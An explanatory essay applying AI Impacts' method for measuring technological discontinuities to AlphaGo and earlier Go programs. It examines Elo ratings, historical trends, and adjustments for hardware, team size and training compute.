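# AlphaGo and the AI Impacts test for a discontinuity in computer Go

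## The AI Impacts test and the place of Go in it

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. For decades, computers played Go worse than any other classic game. A program can search only a small fraction of the possible continuations, and an unfinished game is hard to score because Go has no equivalent of counting the pieces in chess. In October 2015, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui, a professional, by five games to none. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, for years one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

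Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) presented AlphaGo in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. They called its win over Fan Hui the first by a computer against a professional on the full-sized board, and wrote that this feat had seemed at least a decade away. This shows that AlphaGo beat expectations, but Go programs might have been improving steadily towards professional strength without most observers noticing. In that case, AlphaGo surprised people without departing from any trend.

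Researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, plot a technology's past records, extend the trend line, and count how many years early a new record arrived. They call progress far above the extended line a discontinuity. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the work is motivated by a dispute over whether advanced AI will arrive in such a jump, which would be more likely than gradual progress to catch people unprepared and to shift power. The group studies other technologies because their history gives some idea of how often such jumps happen.

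### Ranks and ratings

Applying this to Go requires a number for playing strength. Players are traditionally ranked, starting at about 30 kyu for beginners and counting down to 1 kyu. The amateur dan ranks then count up from 1 to 7, and professionals have a separate scale from 1 dan to 9 dan. Among amateurs, one rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, which is a free move for the weaker player at the start, so a 3 dan who gives a 1 dan two stones should win about half the games. Professional ranks are much closer together, at perhaps a quarter to a third of a stone each. The eight steps from 9 kyu to 1 kyu are therefore worth about eight stones, while the eight steps from the lowest professional rank to the highest are worth at most two or three. This uneven spacing makes the number of ranks gained a poor measure of progress. Ranks also differ between countries, so one association's 2 kyu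 may be another's 5 kyu.

The Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, avoids some of this, because it comes from the results of games. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the expected share of wins for the stronger player is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.32, and P is 1/1.32, or 76 per cent. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. The predictions depend only on differences between ratings, so adding a thousand points to every player's rating would not change them. It therefore means little to say that a program's rating grew by ten per cent in a year, and the natural way to extend a series of Elo ratings is a straight line.

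Katja Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, reasoned similarly about a later AlphaGo. In May 2017 the program beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked human player, and that October DeepMind reported a new version that won 89 games out of 100 against the May version, a lead of about 363 Elo points. So if the May version would have won even 11 games in 100 against Ke Jie, the October version was at least his equal. This assumes, as the Elo formula does, that a lead over another program carries over in full to human opponents, which may not be true.

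The meaning of an Elo point also varies between Go rating lists. The European Go Federation sets its amateur ranks 100 points apart and its professional ranks 30 apart, and adjusts the Elo formula to fit. It expects a 1 kyu to beat a 2 kyu in 71 per cent of games, while the standard formula gives 64 per cent for a 100-point gap. The American Go Association also puts 100 points between these two ranks, but its list gives 83 per cent. A researcher who combines several lists into one trend can therefore create a jump that doesn't reflect an improvement in any program.

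### How AlphaGo worked

Since about 2006, strong Go programs had relied on Monte Carlo tree search. Such a program builds a tree of possible continuations, plays many of them out to the end with fairly random moves, counts how often each candidate move led to a win, and spends more of its remaining time on the candidates that are doing well. AlphaGo kept the tree and added two kinds of neural network. A policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability, which lets the search concentrate on a handful of plausible moves. A value network estimates the chance of winning from a position, so the search can evaluate a line of play before the game is over. At each new position in the tree, AlphaGo combined the value network's estimate with the result of one quick playout and passed the combined value back up the branch. After many thousands of rounds, it played the move it had explored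 most. DeepMind first trained a policy network to imitate human experts, then improved it through self-play, and used positions from self-play to train the value network. Silver and colleagues reported that the networks played at about the level of the best Monte Carlo programs without any search. AlphaGo's lead over those programs came from combining the networks with search.

### From records to years

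AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the procedure as it stood in December 2019. The researchers started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have shown discontinuous progress. Some came from a public bounty and from questions on Facebook and Quora, and others came from image searches for abrupt graphs.

They then had to choose among the many metrics that one invention can affect. For the cotton gin, they considered pounds of cotton per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, and the number of injuries. They excluded metrics that nobody cares about or that someone could design to show a jump, and gave the example of weekly seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street. For Go, the metric could be the rating of the best program on any computer, the rating of the best program on a fixed computer, or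 the cost of playing a game at a given strength. AlphaGo could be a jump on one of these metrics but not on another.

AI Impacts next lists the records, the best performance known at each date. When sources give a range, such as 10 to 12, it uses the lower figure. When they show only that an advance came between two dates, such as 2010 and 2015, it uses the later one.

Estimating the past rate of progress requires most of the judgement. A researcher looks only at what came before the new record, decides whether the trend so far is linear or exponential, and chooses the year in which the current trend began. The rate is the average progress between the first and last points of that trend, not the slope of a line fitted through all the points, so the starting year matters a good deal. When progress speeds up, the researchers generally wait for two fast steps in a row before accepting the faster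 rate, which they apply from the third point. They leave out records with fewer than two earlier points because there is no trend to compare them with. In Go, the obvious question is whether the trend should start before or after the arrival of Monte Carlo tree search.

The rest is arithmetic:

size in years = (new value − last value) / past rate − years since the last record

AI Impacts gives an example in which progress had been running at two units a year, the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and a new development reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. Because of this subtraction, a century without progress followed by a single step that returns to the trend counts as no discontinuity. For exponential trends, the same calculation works on the logarithms of the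 values.

Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below some temperature, are a real example. Between 1911 and 1986, the highest such temperature rose from about 4 to 35 kelvin, or 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a new ceramic reached 93 kelvin. The extra 58 kelvin would have taken 141 years at the old rate. Subtracting the one year that had passed gives the 140 years that AI Impacts reports.

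The group calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large, and uses "substantial" for either. The imaginary jump from 600 to 800 is moderate, but close to the threshold for large. If the past rate had been one and a half units a year, the discontinuity would have been 128 years, which is large. Because the test divides by the past rate, it is also demanding in a field that is already moving fast. A program that appears one year after the previous record has to add more than eleven times the usual annual gain to count as even a moderate discontinuity.

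The shape of the curve fitted to past progress can greatly change how early a technology appears. The Great Eastern, a steamship of 1858, was far larger than its predecessors. It was about 400 years early against an exponential trend, but 11 or 13 years early against a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date and fits the earlier warships better. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the independent researcher Nuño Sempere instead counted the years until someone built a longer ship. That happened in 1899, 41 years later. His measure is reasonable, but it is a different quantity from how far the ship was ahead of a trend, and someone who says that a technology came "decades early" may mean either.

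The last step is to judge whether the new record clearly left a well-formed trend. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity robust if it passes. Katja Grace made these judgements in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). Argon flashes, a very bright light source of 1943, came out about a thousand years ahead of trend, but Grace did not count the jump as robust because the earlier record was too thin to show where the trend was heading. The history of bridge spans is also uneven, but the George Washington Bridge of 1931 was so far outside the usual scatter that it qualified. Only 20 of the 88 substantial discontinuities were robust. A jump of very many years is therefore weak evidence by itself, since a short or ragged series can easily produce one.

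### What AI Impacts did about Go

AI Impacts singled out Go for this treatment. Sempere quotes an earlier version of the group's list of research projects, which invited people to find and measure technologies whose progress might have jumped. The list described recent Go AI as a "particularly important" candidate for a discontinuity, measured by the Elo rating that programs could achieve, "adjusted for hardware". The passage does not name AlphaGo, but it specifies two things that the general method leaves open, the use of Elo as the metric and an adjustment for the computers on which the programs ran. According to the same passage, the group was interested because measured cases supply a base rate for jumps in general, and cases from AI could show whether AI is especially prone to them.

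That measurement is not among AI Impacts' completed studies. Its list of 21 areas of technology, from pyramids to penicillin, does not include Go, and its wiki has no page on Go among the case studies. Its spreadsheet of discontinuities has no entry for Go either, but that does not show that Go went unstudied, because the spreadsheet holds only the jumps that the researchers found. Chess, where they studied progress and found it smooth, is also missing from it.

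Someone may have begun the work and left it unfinished. AI Impacts' *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* (2020) lists candidates that the group had investigated partly or not at all. It contains nothing about Go or any other board game. Some entries come from computing, including the fast Fourier transform and the simplex algorithm, which it notes nobody had looked into. But the introduction mentions around fifty suggestions and the list has only 23, so the absence of Go proves little. AI Impacts' *Promising research projects* (2018), in the version last updated in March 2021, also mentions neither Go nor the search for discontinuities. It does include two related ideas: measuring how much of the progress in a narrow field of AI came from better hardware, and timing how long machines take to go from the weakest human performance to the best.

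AI Impacts did carry out the second of these for Go, in the page by Grace that discusses Ke Jie. The first Go program dates from 1968. By 1987 programs were better than human beginners, and Grace dates superhuman play to 2017, so crossing the human range took at least thirty years. This does not establish whether AlphaGo was a discontinuity, because it gives only an average rate of progress, and a discontinuity is a departure from the rate just before it. Progress could have been steady throughout, or slow for 28 years with a leap at the end.

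In the absence of a finished study of Go, the closest comparison is AI Impacts' study of chess. *Historic trends in chess AI* takes the top program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list at the end of each year, assumes a linear trend in Elo, and finds no discontinuity of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, equalled four years of progress, and part of it came from a switch to faster computers in that year's tests. The victory of IBM's Deep Blue over world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 did not coincide with a discontinuity in this series. Deep Blue was a special-purpose machine, while the Swedish list compares programs on standard hardware. Beating a champion makes headlines whether or not the underlying series has jumped, and the same caution applies to AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol.

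Image recognition was the only other AI trend in the completed set, and it had no substantial discontinuity either. Grace remarked that two trends are not very many. A third might matter, because AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* says the group would think jumps around artificial general intelligence (AGI) more likely if recent AI progress contained at least one substantial discontinuity, and if people had already been working to improve the metric in question. The group had heard the claim that AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program that taught itself Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, was a discontinuity, but had not investigated it. It doubted whether AlphaZero met the second condition, since it was unclear that anyone had put much effort into a single system that plays several games. Strength at Go clearly meets that condition, because people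 had been writing Go programs for nearly half a century. Whether AlphaGo was a substantial discontinuity depends on the ratings.

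## The size of the jump in Go ratings

Before AlphaGo, people measured how well a Go program played in two main ways. Some programs competed on the KGS Go Server, a website that ranks players by their results, and some played exhibition games against strong humans, who usually gave them a handicap.

### Go programs before AlphaGo

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected both kinds of evidence and concluded that Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades. The best data come from Zen, one of the leading programs, which gained nearly one dan a year on KGS between 2009 and 2013. The older data are much worse, and the figures for the 1980s are informed guesses. David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, warned that early programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings.

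Some results are available from 1991 on. The Ing Foundation in Taiwan let the winner of its yearly computer tournament play three strong young players, with prizes for winning at smaller and smaller handicaps. Nick Wedd's website, computer-go.info, lists these games. A program called Goliath won with 17 stones in 1991. No program improved on this until November 1995, when HandTalk won at both 15 and 13 stones. HandTalk won at 11 stones in 1997, and no program ever won the prize for nine.

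Progress sped up after Monte Carlo tree search arrived in 2006. In August 2008, MoGo beat the 8 dan professional Myungwan Kim with a nine-stone handicap, and in March 2012 Zen beat Masaki Takemiya, a 9 dan professional, with four stones. The handicap had not shrunk further by March 2015, when DolBaram beat the 9 dan professional Chikun Cho with four stones and Crazy Stone lost to him with three.

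The KGS ranks follow the same pattern. According to *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, a forum thread from 2011, Zen first held a steady 3 dan rank in August 2010 and reached 5 dan within a year. Another thread, *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), dates the next rank, 6 dan, to March 2012. When DeepMind published its tournament results almost four years later, the highest rank of any program other than AlphaGo was still 6 dan.

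*A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, puts all the exhibition games on one scale. It counts a professional rank as a third of a stone, treats a 9 dan professional as a 9 dan amateur, and values a handicap of n stones at n − ½. On this scale, Goliath's 1991 win against 5 dan amateurs puts it between 12 and 13 kyu, and Zen's win over Takemiya puts it at 5.5 dan. That is a gain of 17 stones in a little over 20 years, or 0.84 stones a year, which agrees well with Grace's estimate.

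### The gap in DeepMind's tournament

Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo against the other programs in a tournament at five seconds a move, and anchored the scale to Fan Hui's rating of 2,908. They entered a single-machine version of AlphaGo and a distributed version that ran on many machines. The distributed version was the one that beat Fan Hui. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) extended the ratings to three later versions.

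| Program | Best KGS rank | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| GnuGo (methods from before Monte Carlo tree search) | 5 kyu | 431 |
| Pachi | 2 dan | 1,298 |
| Zen | 6 dan | 1,888 |
| Crazy Stone, 2015 version | 6 dan | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | none | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, distributed (October 2015) | none | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol, March 2016) | none | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | none | 4,858 |
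| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | none | 5,185 |

AlphaGo was therefore 961 points above Crazy Stone on one machine and 1,211 points above it in distributed form.

The win rate gives a rough check on the rated gap. Running on one machine, AlphaGo won 494 of its 495 games against other programs, or 99.8 per cent. Odds of 494 to 1 correspond to 400 × log10(494), or about 1,080 points, which is close to the rated gap. But this estimate depends on a single lost game, and with three losses it would have been 890. It also mixes Crazy Stone with much weaker opponents. AlphaGo won every game against Crazy Stone, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for that win rate extends down to 97 per cent, which would be a lead of only 600 points.

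The handicap games are more informative because AlphaGo sometimes lost them. Crazy Stone received four stones, worth about three free moves under the rules DeepMind used, and the single-machine version of AlphaGo won 77 per cent of the games. That win rate is worth roughly one more stone, so this version was about four stones stronger than the best earlier program.

### From points to years

AI Impacts has not published the following calculation, which applies its formula to the ratings above, with Crazy Stone as the previous record. The tournament does not show when a program first reached 1,929 points, so under the group's rule for uncertain dates, the record counts from 2015, the year of the version tested. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui less than a year later, but the calculation subtracts a full year for simplicity, which slightly understates the jump.

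What remains is the past rate in Elo points. Silver and colleagues equated one KGS dan with about 230 points, so Zen's dan a year comes to 230 points a year. For the single-machine version,

961 / 230 − 1 = 3.2 years

and for the distributed version the answer is 4.3 years.

The estimated rate of progress depends on the period chosen and the number of points assigned to a rank. If GnuGo represents the programs of 2006, the best rating rose by 1,498 points in the nine years to 2015, or 166 a year. GnuGo and Crazy Stone were ten KGS ranks apart, so a rank was worth about 150 points on average across this range, rather than 230. At 150 points a stone, the long-term trend in games against humans was 125 points a year. Progress was fastest from August 2010 to March 2012, when the best KGS rank rose by three dan in 19 months, or about 440 points a year at 230 points a dan.

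The best rank did not change after March 2012, so measuring the slowdown in ranks gives a rate of zero, and the formula would require dividing by it. But a rank is about 230 points wide, so programs may have improved by up to that much without reaching 7 dan. Over three and a half years, that is at most about 65 points a year.

| Past trend | Points a year | Years early, one machine | Years early, distributed |
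|---|---|---|---|
| KGS ranks, 2010 to 2012 | 440 | 1 | 2 |
| Zen on KGS, 2009 to 2013 | 230 | 3 | 4 |
| GnuGo to Crazy Stone, 2006 to 2015 | 166 | 5 | 6 |
| Games against humans, 1991 to 2012 | 125 | 7 | 9 |
| The slowdown, 2012 to 2015 | 65 at most | 14 at least | 18 at least |

AlphaGo's jump amounts to at least ten years of past progress, the threshold for a moderate discontinuity, only if ratings had been rising by less than 87 points a year for the single-machine version, or less than 110 for the distributed version. Of the five trends, only the slowdown is that slow.

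The slowdown also has the weakest claim to be a trend, because the rank stayed the same and there is no series of records from which to measure a rate. AI Impacts treats a period without records as waiting time and subtracts it. Starting in 2006 seems most natural, because the programs changed method that year, and it gives a jump of five or six years. So AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui was probably not a substantial discontinuity. Even someone who prefers the slow trend would have trouble calling the jump robust, because the earlier history is uneven. In 1995 HandTalk had already cut the Ing handicap by four stones at once, which is about the size of AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone.

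Sarah Constantin (2017), in a review of performance trends across AI, also concluded that neural networks had not clearly beaten the trend in Go. But Constantin relied on DeepMind's chart of the tournament, which compares programs at a single point in time, and dated Crazy Stone to 2008, although DeepMind had tested the 2015 version. This error spreads the gap between the programs over seven years, which makes the jump look smaller than it was.

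### The same test in ranks and against humans

Measured in KGS ranks, the jump nearly disappears. The previous record on this scale was 6 dan, set in March 2012, three and a half years before the Fan Hui match. AlphaGo never had a KGS rank, but the forum user pookpooi, in *AlphaGo second paper released*, converted the ratings into KGS ranks and put the version that beat Fan Hui at 9 dan. At one rank a year, the rise from 6 to 9 dan would take three years, so AlphaGo would have been about half a year behind the trend. Converting the distributed version's lead at 230 points per dan instead puts it at about 11 dan, not quite two years ahead of the trend.

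The jump is smaller than in the Elo version because this calculation counts the slowdown as time in which progress was expected but did not happen. The Elo version starts counting again from Crazy Stone's 2015 rating.

Games against top professionals give a similar result. The line through Goliath in 1991 and Zen in 2012 reaches 8.8 dan by March 2016. That month, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who counts as 9 dan on this scale, so the win was almost exactly on trend. But winning four games out of five shows only that AlphaGo was at least as strong as Lee. If it was two stones stronger than him, it was about two and a half years ahead of the trend.

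These lower figures are worth taking seriously partly because ratings among programs may exaggerate differences in strength against humans. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German 6 dan amateur, beat Crazy Stone in 2014 and Zen in 2015, both by three games to one, which suggests the programs were about one rank weaker than he was. Fan Hui's European rating was a little over 200 points, or two amateur ranks, above Dickhut's. AlphaGo won eight of its ten games against Fan Hui, counting the informal ones, which makes it roughly one rank stronger than he was. Together, these differences put AlphaGo about four ranks above the best earlier programs, while the tournament rating of the same distributed version implies a gap of more than five.

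Handicap results are also hard to compare with ratings. seberle, in *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*, quotes another forum user who compared converting Elo differences into handicap stones to "converting apples to volts". The example was Leela Zero, a later neural-network program, which easily beat a player slightly weaker than Fan Hui in an even game and again when giving two stones. When it gave three stones, it began to play silly moves and lost easily. A human who had won the first two games that easily would probably have won the third.

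Early programs also had weaknesses that people could learn to exploit. HandTalk's Ing results put it at around 6 kyu, but in 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, a 5 kyu amateur who had studied its play, gave it at least 17 stones and won, which suggests it was 21 kyu or worse. Gailly played the commercial version, which may have been weaker, but computer-go.info attributes the result more to his study of the program. If early programs were weaker than their results against opponents who hadn't studied them suggest, then programs improved faster before AlphaGo than those results show, and AlphaGo's jump represents fewer years of progress at the earlier rate.

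### One jump or a steeper trend

AlphaGo kept improving after October 2015. The version that beat Lee Sedol five months later was about 600 points stronger. Master added 1,119 points by January 2017, and Zero added another 327 by that October. Programs had gained 166 points a year since 2006, so these steps were three, six and one years ahead of the trend, which is too small to count as even a moderate discontinuity.

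Taken as a single jump, the AlphaGo versions pass the test for a discontinuity. AlphaGo Zero's rating is 3,256 points above Crazy Stone's. Assuming the same one-year gap before the Fan Hui match, three years passed between them, so the jump came 17 years early at 166 points a year, 11 years early at Zen's rate and 23 years early at the long-run rate. Whether they pass the test therefore depends on whether the AlphaGo versions count as one event or several.

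AI Impacts' method points towards several fast steps, since its researchers usually accept a faster rate of progress after two in a row. The wins over Fan Hui and Lee Sedol would be those two steps. With the same one-year gap before the Fan Hui match, programs gained 1,810 points in the 17 months from Crazy Stone to AlphaGo Lee, or about 1,300 points a year. At that rate, Master would be almost exactly on trend. Other programs also improved quickly, as one would expect if the whole trend had become steeper. Zen beat a 9 dan professional with a three-stone handicap in March 2016, and later that year it won one of three even games against Chikun Cho. In March 2017 both Zen, now called DeepZenGo, and the Chinese program Fine Art beat the 7 dan professional Ryo Ichiriki in even games. By October, pookpooi placed both programs within about a stone of AlphaGo Lee. If that is right, other programs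 took about a year and a half to roughly match the version that beat Lee.

The later Elo figures also deserve less trust than the earlier ones. Silver and colleagues warned in 2017 that AlphaGo's ratings would be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias" without human games to ground them, so they included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, but a perfect score only sets a minimum for its rating. Above that level, the ratings depend on AlphaGo's games against earlier versions of itself. In pookpooi's ranks, Crazy Stone was 5 dan and AlphaGo Zero was 15 dan. At one dan a year, that rise represents ten years of progress. Subtracting three years makes AlphaGo Zero seven years early, which is below the threshold.

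A steeper trend starting in 2015 therefore fits the record better than a single jump, but the evidence for a new trend is weak because there were only four versions of AlphaGo in two years.

### What people had predicted

In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extended the trend of the time and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, five years later, so it was slightly late by the fast trend of 2011. The test in KGS ranks gives the same result at its lower end. By early 2015 programs had gone three years without reaching a higher rank, and anyone extending the trend then would have expected a longer wait.

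Rémi Coulom, who designed Crazy Stone, said in *Wired* in 2014 that it might take ten years for a program to beat the best human Go players. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose research group had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, said it would take five years at most. Bowling was right and Coulom was far too pessimistic, although both were judging the same programs.

Silver and colleagues at DeepMind remarked that the feat had seemed at least a decade away, citing three works from 2000, 2002 and 2014. A forecast of "at least a decade" made in 2000 or 2002 would have been correct. Only the 2014 article, which contains Coulom's estimate, could show that people still held this view shortly before the match. AlphaGo surprised many experts, partly because they had been pessimistic about a trend that had been climbing quickly until 2012.

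Grace found in 2020 that Go programs took more than thirty years to go from beginner to superhuman play. That figure measures how wide the range of human skill is, not the size of a jump, and it averages over very different rates of progress. Programs took about eleven years to gain the roughly five stones between HandTalk's last Ing prize and MoGo's win over Myungwan Kim, and less than four years to gain the next five.

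## How much of the jump came from hardware and effort

AlphaGo ran on more powerful computers than the programs it beat, so part of its lead over Crazy Stone may have come from hardware. This is why AI Impacts wanted Go ratings adjusted for hardware. AI Impacts' *Research topic* explains that people can forecast AI largely from the trend in computing power if faster computers drive most of the progress, but need different evidence if better software does.

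AI Impacts also described a way to estimate how much progress came from hardware, using Go as its example. A researcher measures how much a Go program improves on a faster computer, then estimates how much of the best programs' improvement over the years came from faster computers. The group gave two warnings that apply to AlphaGo. The estimate becomes less reliable as the difference in hardware grows, and programs can't always make use of computers they weren't designed for.

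### The hardware change in chess

The 2008 jump in the Swedish chess ratings shows how to separate hardware from software. That year the testers moved some programs to a new machine with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. The average program gained 120 points. According to Grace, the top of the list had been rising by about 50 points a year, so the new machine accounted for about 2.4 of the four years of progress that AI Impacts measured.

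The rest probably came from software. A new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time. Ratings also jumped on two other lists whose testers hadn't changed computers, which let Grace separate the two causes.

Programmers on the KGS Go server could use any computer they liked, and Grace noted that they tended to use more powerful ones for important competitions. The past trend in Go therefore includes an unknown amount of hardware progress.

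### AlphaGo on smaller and larger machines

In DeepMind's tournament, every program except the distributed AlphaGo ran on a single machine with the same specifications. Silver and colleagues gave each program the best configuration it supported. Crazy Stone used 32 CPUs (ordinary processors), Pachi 16 and Zen 8. The single-machine AlphaGo used 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, graphics chips that run neural networks much faster than CPUs. None of the rival programs used a GPU.

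DeepMind also tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, with two seconds per move. The number of search threads in the table is the number of continuations the program explored at the same time.

| Search threads | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| 1 | 48 | 8 | 2,203 |
| 40 | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| 40 | 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| 40 | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| 12 | 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
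| 24 | 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
| 40 | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| 64 | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

Even the weakest of these versions is rated 252 points above Crazy Stone's 1,929. That comparison is rough because the ratings in this table come from games between versions of AlphaGo.

Adding a second GPU raised AlphaGo's Elo rating by 557 points, and adding six more raised it by another 152. With one GPU, the 40 threads were probably waiting for the networks to evaluate their positions, so a version designed for one GPU might have been rated higher than 2,181.

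The cluster of 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs that DeepMind used against Fan Hui raised AlphaGo's rating by 250 points over the single-machine version. That is about a fifth of the distributed version's lead over Crazy Stone, so AlphaGo already had most of that lead on one machine. A cluster 60 per cent larger added only another 28 points.

### Subtracting the hardware

Grace's 2013 report is the natural starting point for estimating how much older programs would have gained from AlphaGo's hardware. It includes experiments on three of them, Pachi, MoGo and the much weaker FatMan. Doubling the computing power added about 100 points in the middle of the range and less at the top. A 100-point gain means that a program wins about 65 per cent of its games against a copy of itself with half the computing power.

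Closing the 961-point single-machine gap this way would take 9.6 doublings, or about 780 times Crazy Stone's computing power. AlphaGo had only 1.5 times as many CPUs, which would account for about 60 points.

The GPUs are harder to convert into CPUs, because the number of CPUs that can replace one depends on the program. For hardware to explain the whole gap, each GPU would have to equal about 3,100 CPUs, which isn't realistic. If a GPU equals 100 CPUs, a round number used only for illustration, hardware explains about 470 of the 961 points. For the distributed version, it explains 920 of 1,211. Both figures are probably too high, because extra hardware adds fewer points as programs get stronger. AlphaGo gained only about 55 points per doubling between the single machine and the cluster that played Fan Hui.

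Converting what remains into years requires adjusting the past trend as well, since earlier programs also benefited from faster computers. Grace's data suggested that hardware accounted for around half of the progress in Go. Of the 166 points a year that programs gained between 2006 and 2015, that leaves about 83 for software. If GPUs count for nothing, the calculation for the single machine is

(961 − 58) / 83 − 1 = 9.9 years

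| Version | Assumed value of one GPU | Points left after hardware | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | nothing | 903 | 9.9 |
| One machine | 100 CPUs | 488 | 4.9 |
| Distributed | nothing | 688 | 7.3 |
| Distributed | 100 CPUs | 291 | 2.5 |

Without any adjustment, AlphaGo was five or six years ahead of the same trend. Adjusting for hardware can make the jump look larger, because it halves the past rate of progress but sometimes removes only a little of AlphaGo's lead.

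All the single machines had the same specifications, so one could argue that the other programs' failure to use GPUs was a weakness in their software. All 961 points would then count as software progress, and AlphaGo would be 10.6 years early, which is past the ten-year threshold. The estimates would also increase if software contributed a smaller share of the past trend. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats, with low confidence, an estimate that algorithms contribute 50 to 100 per cent as much as hardware, which is a third to a half of the total. If software's share was a third, the four estimates in the table become 15, 8, 11 and 4 years.

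But that range comes from Grace's survey of six fields, and the estimate for Go was about half. Even this estimate is too rough to distinguish 9.9 years from 10.6. The hardware-adjusted jump might be a moderate discontinuity, but it would be hard to call it a robust one because the result depends so much on how one counts a GPU.

### A large team against small ones

Miles Brundage, a researcher who studies AI policy and forecasting, argued in early 2016 that the trend also needed adjusting for effort. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, while most other Go programs came from one or two people or a university group. Brundage wrote that comparing the distributed AlphaGo with Crazy Stone therefore means comparing what a large team of experts can do with an enormous computer to what a small team can do with a modest one. One should expect faster progress when a field suddenly gets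 far more people and money. Brundage thought there had probably been some gain on equal hardware, but considered it unclear whether AlphaGo had departed from a properly adjusted trend.

The single-machine results weaken part of this argument. The cluster is the most striking difference in resources, but AlphaGo would have been far ahead without it, on the same kind of machine that DeepMind gave to Crazy Stone.

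The effect of team size is harder to assess because nobody has measured it for progress in Go. If progress were proportional to team size, a team ten times as large would gain 830 points a year from software, ten times the earlier rate, and could produce the single-machine lead in a little over a year. That assumption is generous, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

Grace listed nine programs by individuals or pairs and five by university groups. Together their developers may well have outnumbered the AlphaGo team, although not all the programs were active at the same time. DeepMind differed in having many people work on one program instead of each writing their own.

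The jump still counts in AI Impacts' test even if effort explains all of it. Brundage's argument matters more for predicting when such jumps will happen, since outsiders can sometimes foresee a sudden increase in investment. About a year before the Fan Hui match became public, game AI experts at a gathering generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go.

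### The networks before AlphaGo

AlphaGo's methods were less of a departure than its rating, because other people were already using neural networks to play Go. Silver and colleagues compared their work with two earlier networks that had learned to predict expert moves. Four members of the AlphaGo team had built one, and two outside researchers had built the other. Playing without search, the first won 11 per cent of its games against Pachi, and the second won 12 per cent against Fuego, a slightly weaker program. The best earlier network from another group predicted 44.4 per cent of expert moves correctly, compared with 57 per cent for AlphaGo's.

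After further training through self-play, AlphaGo's policy network won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, again without search. If Pachi was equally strong in both tests, going from 11 to 85 per cent is a gain of about 660 Elo points.

This was still not enough to beat the best programs. The policy network that AlphaGo used in its search had a rating of 1,517 when it played alone and won only 8 per cent of its games against Crazy Stone. DeepMind's statement that its networks matched state-of-the-art programs without search is therefore true of Pachi, the strongest open-source program, but not of the strongest commercial ones.

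To see what each network contributed, DeepMind tested AlphaGo with parts removed. With neither network, using only Monte Carlo tree search on 48 CPUs, it was rated 1,457, well below Crazy Stone on 32 CPUs. DeepMind's search code and extra CPUs therefore can't account for the lead. Adding the policy network raised the rating to 2,416, and adding the value network as well raised it to 2,890.

Small teams were already combining tree search with a network that suggests moves. One or two people at Facebook had built Darkforest, whose best version used this combination and held a solid 5 dan rank on KGS, two or three dan higher than a few months earlier. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen was briefly ranked around 7 dan, reportedly because its author had added neural networks. That would have ended computer Go's long plateau at 6 dan even without AlphaGo.

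The version of AlphaGo with only a policy network was 487 points above Crazy Stone, about half the lead that the full AlphaGo had on a single machine. So other programs might soon have made roughly half of the jump, although probably not as quickly. The other half came from the value network, which would have been harder for a small team to build.

Darkforest would have been a better opponent than Crazy Stone for a comparison on equal hardware, because it used GPUs, as AlphaGo did. But it wasn't in DeepMind's tournament, and it went offline after AlphaGo's victory.

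### The cost of training

The calculations above count only the computers the programs played on. Martínez-Plumed, Avin, Brundage and colleagues (2018) proposed judging AI progress by both a system's performance and all the resources used to develop and run it, including data, expert knowledge, human oversight and computing power. Much of AlphaGo's computing took place before the first game.

DeepMind trained the policy network on human games with 50 GPUs for about three weeks. It then used 50 GPUs for a day to improve the network through self-play, and for a week to train the value network. The total is about 1,450 GPU-days, or four years on a single GPU. This excludes the computation for the 30 million self-play games that produced positions for the value network. DeepMind took each position from a different game because a network trained on many positions from the same games memorised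 who had won.

This training saved a great deal of computing during play. One evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as playing out many games with the strong policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation. Adjusting only for the hardware used during play therefore attributes to software strength that came partly from the computing power DeepMind used in training. Older programs also needed some training, so the right correction depends on how much computing their developers used for it, which is mostly unknown.

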